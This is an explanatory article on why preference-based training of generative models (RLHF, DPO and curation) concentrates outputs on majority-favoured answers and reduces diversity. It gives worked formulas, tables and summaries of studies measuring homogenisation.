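# Why generative systems that aggregate preferences produce similar outputs, and what that does to diversity

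## What are these systems, and what counts as diversity?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new content, such as text, images or music, after training on many examples. The same request can produce different results because the model draws each result at random from a set of probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the training method behind ChatGPT, defines a language model as one that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output distribution is the full list of these probabilities for one prompt. Suppose a model answers the request "Name a tree" with "oak" 95 times in a hundred and with elm, maple or birch the other five. Each answer is correct, and a user who asks only once cannot notice the lack of variety, because it is a property of the whole distribution.

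Training on existing text or images sets the first version of that distribution. In a preference-aggregating generative system, the combined choices of many people then reshape it. These choices may be ratings, comparisons between two answers, upvotes, or the pictures users keep. Because people disagree, the system needs a rule for turning many opinions into one result, and the rule can decide the outcome. Suppose three people rank three drawings A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. If each person votes for a favourite, A wins by three to two. If each person gives two points to their top drawing and one to the next (the Borda count), B beats A by seven points to six. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, explains both rules and treats the choice between them as a value judgment.

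### How people's choices enter

For chatbots, the choices come largely from paid annotators. An annotator sees a prompt, such as a request to explain rain to a six-year-old, and two answers from the model, then marks the better one. Some developers have annotators compare more than two answers at a time. The 2019 study had people pick the best of four, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, had them rank four to nine. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

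Users of image generators contribute preferences without being hired to do so. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, takes prompts in a public channel on the chat platform Discord and returns four pictures for each, from which the user picks one to enlarge. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded the channel's public history and built a dataset of 4,692,751 images from about 1.7 million different prompts. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of a user who requests a "butterfly going to the bathroom" and enlarges one of the four versions. Only the enlarged version enters JourneyDB.

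Curation means selecting some outputs from a pool of K candidates to keep, share or train on. In the Midjourney case, K is four. The selected pictures can also shape other models. For example, *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, lists JourneyDB among its training and evaluation datasets. Recursive retraining means training each new model on selected outputs of the previous one. Reference data is a fixed body of data, usually human-made, that a developer mixes into every round.

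A click is weaker evidence of taste than a considered comparison, because someone may enlarge a picture to inspect a flaw. According to the Stanford chapter, habit, fatigue and context can also make people's choices differ from what they want. The mathematical work on curation mostly sets this problem aside and treats each choice as a noisy sign of an underlying preference.

### Reward and the Bradley-Terry model

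The strength of that preference is the reward, written r(x) for an output x. Nobody observes it directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects it to the choices that people make:

P(x over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

Here e is the constant 2.718. If answer x has a reward of 2 and answer y a reward of 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so x wins with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, because it depends only on the gap between them. With a gap of three points, the higher-reward answer wins 95% of the time. With more than two candidates, the denominator sums over all of them. Four pictures with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 win with probabilities of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Ferbach and colleagues apply this multi-candidate version to Midjourney's grid of four pictures.

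A 73% win rate for x over y can arise in two very different ways. Every annotator may mildly prefer x but sometimes choose y, or 73% of annotators may always choose x while the rest always choose y. The formula gives each output the same single reward in both cases, so the rewards don't show whether the disagreement was within each person or between two groups.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

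Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses estimated rewards to change a model's output distribution. Lambert divides it into three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model on example dialogues until it can follow instructions.
2. Annotators compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the answer's reward.
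3. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

For InstructGPT, the first step used about 10,000 examples, the second 33,000 prompts and the third 31,000. Leading models now go through many rounds of training that combine RLHF with imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A chatbot's narrow answers are therefore not, on their own, evidence that RLHF made them narrow.

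The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The optimiser then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, averaged using the new probabilities as weights. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and training moves the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the favoured answer's reward is one point higher, the move raises the average reward by 0.4. With β at 1, the penalty of 0.37 cancels nearly all of that gain. With β at 0.1, the penalty is below 0.04, and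 moving on to 99/1 adds more to the reward than to the penalty. At that split, the model almost never gives the answer that fewer people prefer.

### Three levels of homogenisation

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. Researchers use these terms for several different things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of the vocabulary, distinguishes homogenisation within individual models, across models, and in work that people produce with AI. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity within a model by giving it the same open-ended request 50 times and comparing the answers, and similarity across models by comparing different models' answers. Users encounter the first kind when they ask a chatbot to try again, and the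 second when they ask a different chatbot for a fresh idea.

Diversity can narrow within a model without narrowing across models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 requests for a one-word answer, eight times each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, while the usual answer across models was cheddar, and it named mango as its fruit all eight times. These answers show no variety within the model but add some across models. Conversely, if two models both split evenly between "oak" and "elm", each has some variety, but a user gains nothing by consulting the second. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) use a scheme from ecology to report separately the diversity within each model, among the models' average answers, and across the whole pool.

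Users' finished work can differ further from the system's output distribution, because a person can copy an answer, rewrite it or take only a hint from it. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, recruited people to write short stories and scientific hypotheses. When everyone used the assistant, pieces that a person and the AI both contributed to were more varied than copied AI answers but less varied than pieces by people alone. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over many iterations in networks of participants. Diversity fell steadily in the AI-only network, while the mixed network of people and AI started out less diverse and ended as the most diverse of all. That experiment measured diversity by overlap in vocabulary, so it is stronger evidence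 about variety in wording than in plots.

Individual works can also improve while the collection becomes less diverse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but resembled each other more. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended that experiment with plots from ten AI personas, and suggests that the similarity may come from giving every writer the same assistant in the same configuration. If so, the diversity of finished work depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself.

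Whether variety is desirable depends on the request. Dhingra points out that a question about the capital of France should get the same answer every time, while a brainstorm should produce different ones. Some requests need both consistency and variety. A patient with severe chronic pain, for example, needs consistent facts about dosage and a wide range of possible treatments. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, which argues that homogenisation should be a central concern in AI safety, offers a framework in which the people concerned specify their own context and values. Any measurement of diversity depends on a decision of this kind about which differences count.

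### Measures of diversity

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next output is. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. A 50/50 split between two outputs gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is 1 bit. A 99/1 split gives 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.06 for the 99/1 split, so the 99/1 split behaves in practice like a single output.

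The number of distinct outputs is easier to grasp but also easier to misread. It is two for both splits, however rare one of the outputs is. The count also depends on the number of samples, since an answer with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that the models compared time to 37 different things. The effective number was only 6.2, because 80.5% of the responses used a river. Many of the rarer comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that committed to one, the effective number fell to 1.9.

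Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so researchers often measure average pairwise similarity instead. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researchers average the similarity over all pairs. With one widely used embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already score about 0.7. An average of 0.8 is therefore much less alarming than it would be if the baseline were near zero. Length and layout can also distort the result. In a pilot, Parikh found that one model scored as unusual on an embedding measure mainly because it was wordy and formatted its answers differently, which is why the census compares single words exactly. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026)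 describes other common measures, including the variety of word sequences and the variety of opinions in the outputs.

The variance of reward, a measure from the theory of retraining, is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the mean reward. If it is above zero, the model still produces at least two different outputs. A variance of zero does not mean the outputs are identical, because a thousand different pictures may all have the same reward.

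The table shows these measures for the two splits. Similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones. In the 99/1 split, the more common output has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 0.

| Measure | 50/50 split | 99/1 split |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.08 |
| Effective number of outputs | 2 | 1.06 |
| Number of distinct outputs | 2 | 2 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.50 | 0.98 |
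| Variance of reward | 1 | 0.04 |

### Two groups and one illustrator

None of these measures records whose preferred outputs survive. Suppose an image generator illustrates children's stories. One group wants watercolours, another wants ink drawings, and both groups' choices feed into each new version. Three properties describe how such a process affects the two groups in the long run. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) defines them formally for a developer and a public who take turns selecting outputs.

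Coverage means that outputs favoured by only one party keep some probability in the long run. If only one party favours ink drawings, they satisfy coverage when their share of the output settles at 2%, but not when it halves with every round, because the share then approaches zero even though it never reaches it.

Symmetric influence means that swapping the two groups' preferences leaves the result unchanged. If one group prefers watercolour and the other prefers ink, the generator might produce 80% watercolours. If the groups then swapped preferences and it still produced 80% watercolours, it would be giving neither group special weight. If it switched to 80% ink drawings, one group would be getting its way whatever it wanted. Symmetric influence is narrower than fairness, since many people would want a group nine times as large to count for more.

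In pluralistic curation, each selection follows one preference drawn at random from several. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) draw one preference with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.7 for the preference for watercolour, that preference decides seven selections in ten on average. The value of q can represent the relative size of the two groups or a deliberate decision about how much say each should have.

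Path dependence means that the long-run result depends on the starting distribution, the order of selection or chance events early on. Two copies of the generator might serve identical users but end up with different long-run shares of watercolours because one started with 60% and the other with 40%.

The properties are separate. A generator that always ends up producing only watercolours, because its developer listens to only one group, shows no path dependence, but it lacks both coverage and symmetric influence. A generator that ends up producing only the style that was more common at the start has symmetric influence, because swapping people's tastes would not change which style started ahead. But it lacks coverage, because it drives out the other style, and it is path dependent, because the starting mix alone determines which style survives.

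## Why does training on pooled preferences favour the majority's answer?

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer y to answer y', and a developer trains a model on their choices. With typical settings, the model that best meets the training objective gives y about 99.9999% of the time, not 80%. The way the objective turns rewards into probabilities causes this, even if the reward model is perfect and every annotator gives a considered opinion.

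### From rewards to probabilities

Exactly one output distribution maximises the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for output y, r(y) is the output's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divides the result by Z.

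Lambert gives a short proof in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models. If π* is the distribution above, the objective for any distribution π can be rearranged into a constant minus β × KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z cancels out when we compare two outputs:

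π(y) / π(y') = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y')] × e^((r(y) − r(y'))/β)

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the rewards. If a share p of choices favours y, the reward gap that fits those choices is ln(p/(1−p)). Putting this gap into the formula gives

odds of y after training = reference odds of y × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Their result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

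If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the reference odds are 1 and only the second factor matters. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. An 80/20 split means odds of 4 to 1, which become 1,048,576 to 1, so the model gives the minority's answer about once in a million attempts. A 55/45 split means odds of 1.22 to 1, which become about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer about 88% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the majority's answer, for different splits and values of β.

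| Annotators who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | 98.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β is 1, the exponent is also 1, so the output matches the annotators' split. A smaller β makes the penalty for moving away from the minority's answer small compared with the reward gained, so the optimum shifts further towards the majority's answer.

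This also happens with longer lists of options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference model favours none of the options, a model trained with a β of 0.1 chooses a higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

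When there are more than two options, training favours the output with the highest fitted reward, which may not be most people's first choice. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work that analyses reward fitting as a form of the Borda count, under which the favourite of most voters can lose.

The formula also applies to choices that nobody cares much about. If annotators pick one of two synonyms 55% of the time, a model trained with β at 0.1 uses it 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also give an example from mathematics, where the effect matters more. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. With the same β, the model uses coordinates in only 1.7% of its attempts. If a problem can only be solved with coordinates, the model has about a 16% chance of using them at least once in ten attempts, compared with 99% for a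 model that kept the 60/40 split.

### How weak is the penalty in practice?

Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β for RLHF and DPO between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. According to Lambert, the 2019 study that first applied the method to language models used a controller that raised β when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Developers later returned to small fixed values. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses 0.05, which makes the exponent 20.

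Some recent systems have no such penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapse less severe in a model for command-line tasks but also lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert links the change to rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics, because these are harder to exploit than a reward model's estimates. These cases are only partly relevant to pooled preferences, since there is no majority of annotators to amplify when a program judges the outputs.

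With no penalty, even the smallest majority determines every output. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51/49 split between two answers. The reward model correctly gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so the model that earns the highest average reward gives that answer every time.

### When the reference model decides the winner

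We have assumed so far that the reference model is neutral, but real ones rarely are. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for training that almost entirely disregards a minority's preferences, and they attribute it to the reference model's bias.

One of their example prompts asks the model to suggest a drink. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 99% of the time. With β at 1, the odds of coffee after training are 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, so the model still suggests coffee 98.5% of the time. The same β gave proportional output with a neutral reference model, but here it preserves most of the reference model's bias.

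A smaller β gives the annotators more influence, but it produces a 60/40 split only by coincidence. With β at 0.1, the model suggests tea 37% of the time, and with β at 0.05, it suggests tea 97% of the time. The two drinks are equally likely when β is about 0.088. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that two outputs are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds. They tested it in a small simulation with two good outputs, one with a higher reward and the other with a higher reference probability. The rule predicted a switch at a β of about 0.132, and the favoured output did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

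A developer who lowers β therefore trades a bias towards what the reference model already said for a bias towards whatever scores highest.

Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly reference models divide probability between two answers to the same prompt, using answers written by versions of two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is part of the cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks rapidly as the text grows. If each extra token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make an answer about a thousand times less likely.

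This evidence concerns exact wordings, so it is weaker evidence about ideas. A model might give a hundred ways of recommending tea a probability of 0.5% each, and a single way of recommending coffee a probability of 50%. Comparing the coffee wording with any one of the tea wordings would make coffee look a hundred times more likely, even though the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

The reference model that preference training starts from can be too varied as well as too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training and teaches a model to imitate examples. The outputs could be less varied or more varied than those examples, depending on the model and dataset.

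### A collapsed optimum by design

GX-Chen and colleagues asked what model training would produce if it worked perfectly, with unlimited computing power. They concluded that, under common settings, this optimal model often concentrates on one kind of output, so better optimisation would bring a model closer to collapse. Many other explanations attribute lost diversity to faulty training, such as too little exploration of alternatives.

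They describe two ways this can happen. In the first, two outputs start with the same probability but have slightly different rewards. If the gap is 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they call common, the output with the higher reward becomes e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) times as likely as the other, even though the difference in reward may be too small for any user to notice.

In the second case, the outputs have equal rewards, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If every tree earns the same reward and the reference model answers "Name a tree" with "oak" 95% of the time, the trained model will still do so at the optimum. Preference training neither causes nor corrects this imbalance.

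GX-Chen and colleagues also reject a popular explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence, arguing that the shape of the target distribution matters more. RLHF normally uses the "reverse" direction, which averages over the new model's outputs. Textbooks call it mode-seeking because a simple model that can represent only one peak will settle on one peak of a complicated target. A large language model can represent many peaks at once, so successful training reproduces every peak in the target. Switching to the other direction gives a different target, which can be just as concentrated.

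*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula but reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that any output the reference model could produce keeps some probability, because e^(r/β) is never zero. This is correct, so a single round of training never removes an output completely. But by this standard, an output is preserved even if its probability is one in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward output to have a high probability, which is closer to what a user would mean by variety.

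### Is the penalty to blame, or the pursuit of reward?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. This sounds odd at first, since a stronger penalty gives the minority's answer more room in the table above. Their point is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into two parts:

−KL(π, π_ref) = entropy of π + average of ln π_ref(y) over the outputs of π

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Lowering β lets the model learn more from annotators but also reduces the reward for variety. Training methods that give the two parts separate settings avoid this trade-off.

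Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising the average reward, with the penalty merely resisting the collapse. They study how probabilities change during training. Under a simple form of gradient ascent, the logarithm of the odds between outputs i and j changes at the rate

p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Popular outputs get larger updates because the formula multiplies each advantage by the output's probability.

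Suppose a model gives two good answers, worth 1 point each, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer, worth 0 points, with a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first gets an update of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the second gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The first answer becomes even more likely relative to the second, although both are equally good.

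Sinha and colleagues also trained models on a small grid with four equally rewarding regions. Training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, concentrated most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploration. This supports their account, because the regions were equally rewarding and a difference in quality therefore can't explain the result.

Their claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. If all outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and their odds don't change. In the example above, the drift slows as the bad answer disappears and the average reward approaches 1. The effect also depends on the update rule. A rule that changed each output's log-probability by its advantage alone would leave the odds between the two good answers unchanged.

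The two accounts differ most clearly when outputs have equal rewards. With any penalty above zero, the single optimum keeps the reference model's odds between those outputs. Without a penalty, every mixture of the best outputs earns the same average reward, so the result depends on the path of training. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end if it ran to completion, while Sinha and colleagues describe what can happen along the way. When rewards are unequal, both accounts predict that the output with the higher reward gains probability if the penalty is weak and the starting odds are even.

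### Annotators prefer familiar text

Both accounts take the rewards as given, but annotators may share a preference for conventional answers, which would make the rewards themselves favour narrow output. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias. The paper bases this idea on findings from psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better written.

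To estimate the bias, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then measured how typical each answer was by computing its average log-probability per token under a base model, which is a language model before any training on instructions or preferences. Their model of the reward is

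r(y) = true quality + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

A positive α means that people rate the more typical answer higher when the answers are otherwise equal. Zhang and colleagues estimated α using two base models, and got 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable under a base model and better for the reader, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

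Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to a power:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Suppose a model tells four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. After training, the shares are about 87%, 13%, 0.8% and 0.01%. Because the jokes are equally good, their shares would have stayed the same without typicality bias, which favours the joke that was already the most common.

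The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the whole-answer figure is 100 times the per-token average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The jokes show what the formula does with very short answers and don't predict the size of the effect for essays.

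More data would not remove the bias, because a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of what annotators choose. If they choose familiar text, even a perfect reward model will reward familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the same point. Typicality bias can also create a majority when no group has a settled opinion, because each annotator leans slightly towards the conventional answer.

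### Does real training reach the optimum?

The figures in the table assume that training reaches the exact optimum, but in practice developers stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. Lambert shows a training run of about a million episodes with no KL penalty (β at zero), in which the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then levelled off unevenly. A model trained without the penalty therefore doesn't necessarily move without limit in the time that developers train it.

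The penalty in the code may also differ from the penalty in the formula. Training programs can't compute the KL divergence over every possible text, so they estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four common ways of doing this and found that only one pushes the model in the correct direction on average. In one of the faulty versions, the average push is zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect however high the developer sets β. The version common in GRPO also gives a biased push, so training doesn't optimise the stated objective. Two of the faulty versions made training unstable or caused it to fail when the researchers trained models on mathematics problems. A published value of β is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a real system amplifies majorities.

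### Does the reward model record disagreement accurately?

The derivation also assumes that the reward model's predictions reflect how divided people are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two datasets with several annotators for each pair of answers. After setting aside cases in which everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference, they found real disagreement in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then trained reward models, which predicted similarly decisive preferences for divided pairs and for pairs on which people agreed.

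One reason is that developers often reduce several annotations to a majority vote before training the reward model, so a three-to-one vote looks the same as a four-to-zero vote. But the problem remained when researchers trained on every individual annotation.

This adds a second stage of amplification. With majority-vote labels, one of their reward models gave the preferred answer an average win probability of 79% on pairs where people agreed. If it gave the same 79% to the majority's answer on a pair where people split 55/45, that answer would rise to 99.9998% with β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, compared with 88% under an accurate reward model. The table therefore understates the effect on such pairs.

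### When favouring the majority helps

Some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Developers can reduce noise with better instructions, but they lose information if they treat signal the same way.

HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), shows how much depends on this distinction. For part of it, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of pairs and that much of this is thought to be random noise. (Xiao and colleagues attribute the same 37% to the annotators of InstructGPT, so its origin is unclear.)

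Suppose all of the disagreement is noise and every rater is equally error-prone. Two raters would disagree 37% of the time if each picked the worse answer about 24.5% of the time. A model that gave answers in proportion to the raters' choices would give the worse answer about a quarter of the time. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, it would do so about once in 77,000 attempts. In this case, amplifying the majority removes almost all of the errors, much as a vote among many witnesses is more reliable than one witness.

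Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 24.5% of raters always want a different kind of answer from the rest. Two randomly chosen raters would again disagree 37% of the time. The share p is also the same as before, so training would produce the same model, with the less popular answer reduced to a probability of one in 77,000. But this time, nearly a quarter of the people would almost never get the answer they want.

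Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between annotators more often reflects careless choices or settled minority tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, over 75% of disagreements involved things like the preferred length or complexity of an answer, or an ambiguous request. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question on gold and silver necklaces should get a 356-word answer or a 53-word one. But that analysis left out pairs with only slight preferences, where careless choices may be more common, and it used different datasets from HH-RLHF. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between standard training and fully proportional output, and they suggest noise as one reason. Showing the same pairs to the same annotators twice would help to separate the explanations, since people with a settled minority taste will repeat their choices more often than people who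 choose carelessly.

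## How much diversity do preference-trained models lose?

In Olmo 3, an open family of language models, training after the base model stage removed nearly two-thirds of the variety in meaning among answers to the same prompt. Preference training accounted for 4 to 23 percentage points of that loss, depending on the training before it. Amplification of majorities is only one possible cause of narrow output, and measurements on real models can only partly separate it from the others.

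### Which training stage does the damage?

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), examined each stage of the RLHF process. It found that RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. But as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, the study found no meaningful difference in diversity when models followed general instructions.

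Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity stage by stage. They used 13 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 because its developers had released a version after every stage. They tested each version on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety in meaning as the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

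The versions follow three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** is a reasoning model. It first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.
- **Instruct** answers without written reasoning. It started from Think's first stage, imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
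- **RL-Zero** skipped imitation and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitation) | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% | 93% |

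The −38 for Instruct compares it with the base model, but Instruct started from a version of Think that had already lost 62 points. Imitating the broader examples raised its diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Because the same training method reduced diversity in one model and increased it in another, Karouzos and colleagues point to the data more than the method. They also note that retraining an already narrow model may behave differently from training a fresh one, so this is not a clean test of how many teachers a model needs.

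DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left to lose. On three mathematics and code tasks, DPO even made Think's answers slightly more varied.

RL-Zero kept some variety even though its training had no KL penalty to limit how strongly it favored the highest-scoring answer. A program that checks answers often gives every correct one the same reward, so many different answers can share the highest score. Some of RL-Zero's variety also came from mistakes. Its versions solved 50–61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Think solved 93%.

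The trained models lost variety in meaning, not in wording. The score for variety in word sequences in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for sixteen from Think or Instruct. Yet an automated judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

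Karouzos and colleagues also switched off Think's written reasoning to see whether the format caused the low diversity. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, but diversity did not recover. They conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot fix the problem on their own. That conclusion goes further than their test supports, because they did not try rewording the prompts.

These figures describe variety within one model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured differences between models at matching stages of two open training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The average embedding distance between models was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Most of the measured convergence in meaning therefore coincided with preference training. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines,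 so similar training data may explain some of the convergence.

### Can users still get a different answer by asking?

A narrow default matters less if a model readily changes its answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this ability, which they call steerability, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each fitting one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual autonomy against loyalty to the group. For each of six disagreements, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for twelve runs per model. They kept work and family out of the training questions to see whether the effects would spread to those topics.

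Supervised fine-tuning soon led GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family. This is unsurprising, since every training example took that side. A more informative test was to tell the models to answer from the opposite point of view. They could do this before training, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the instruction. The same happened with RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

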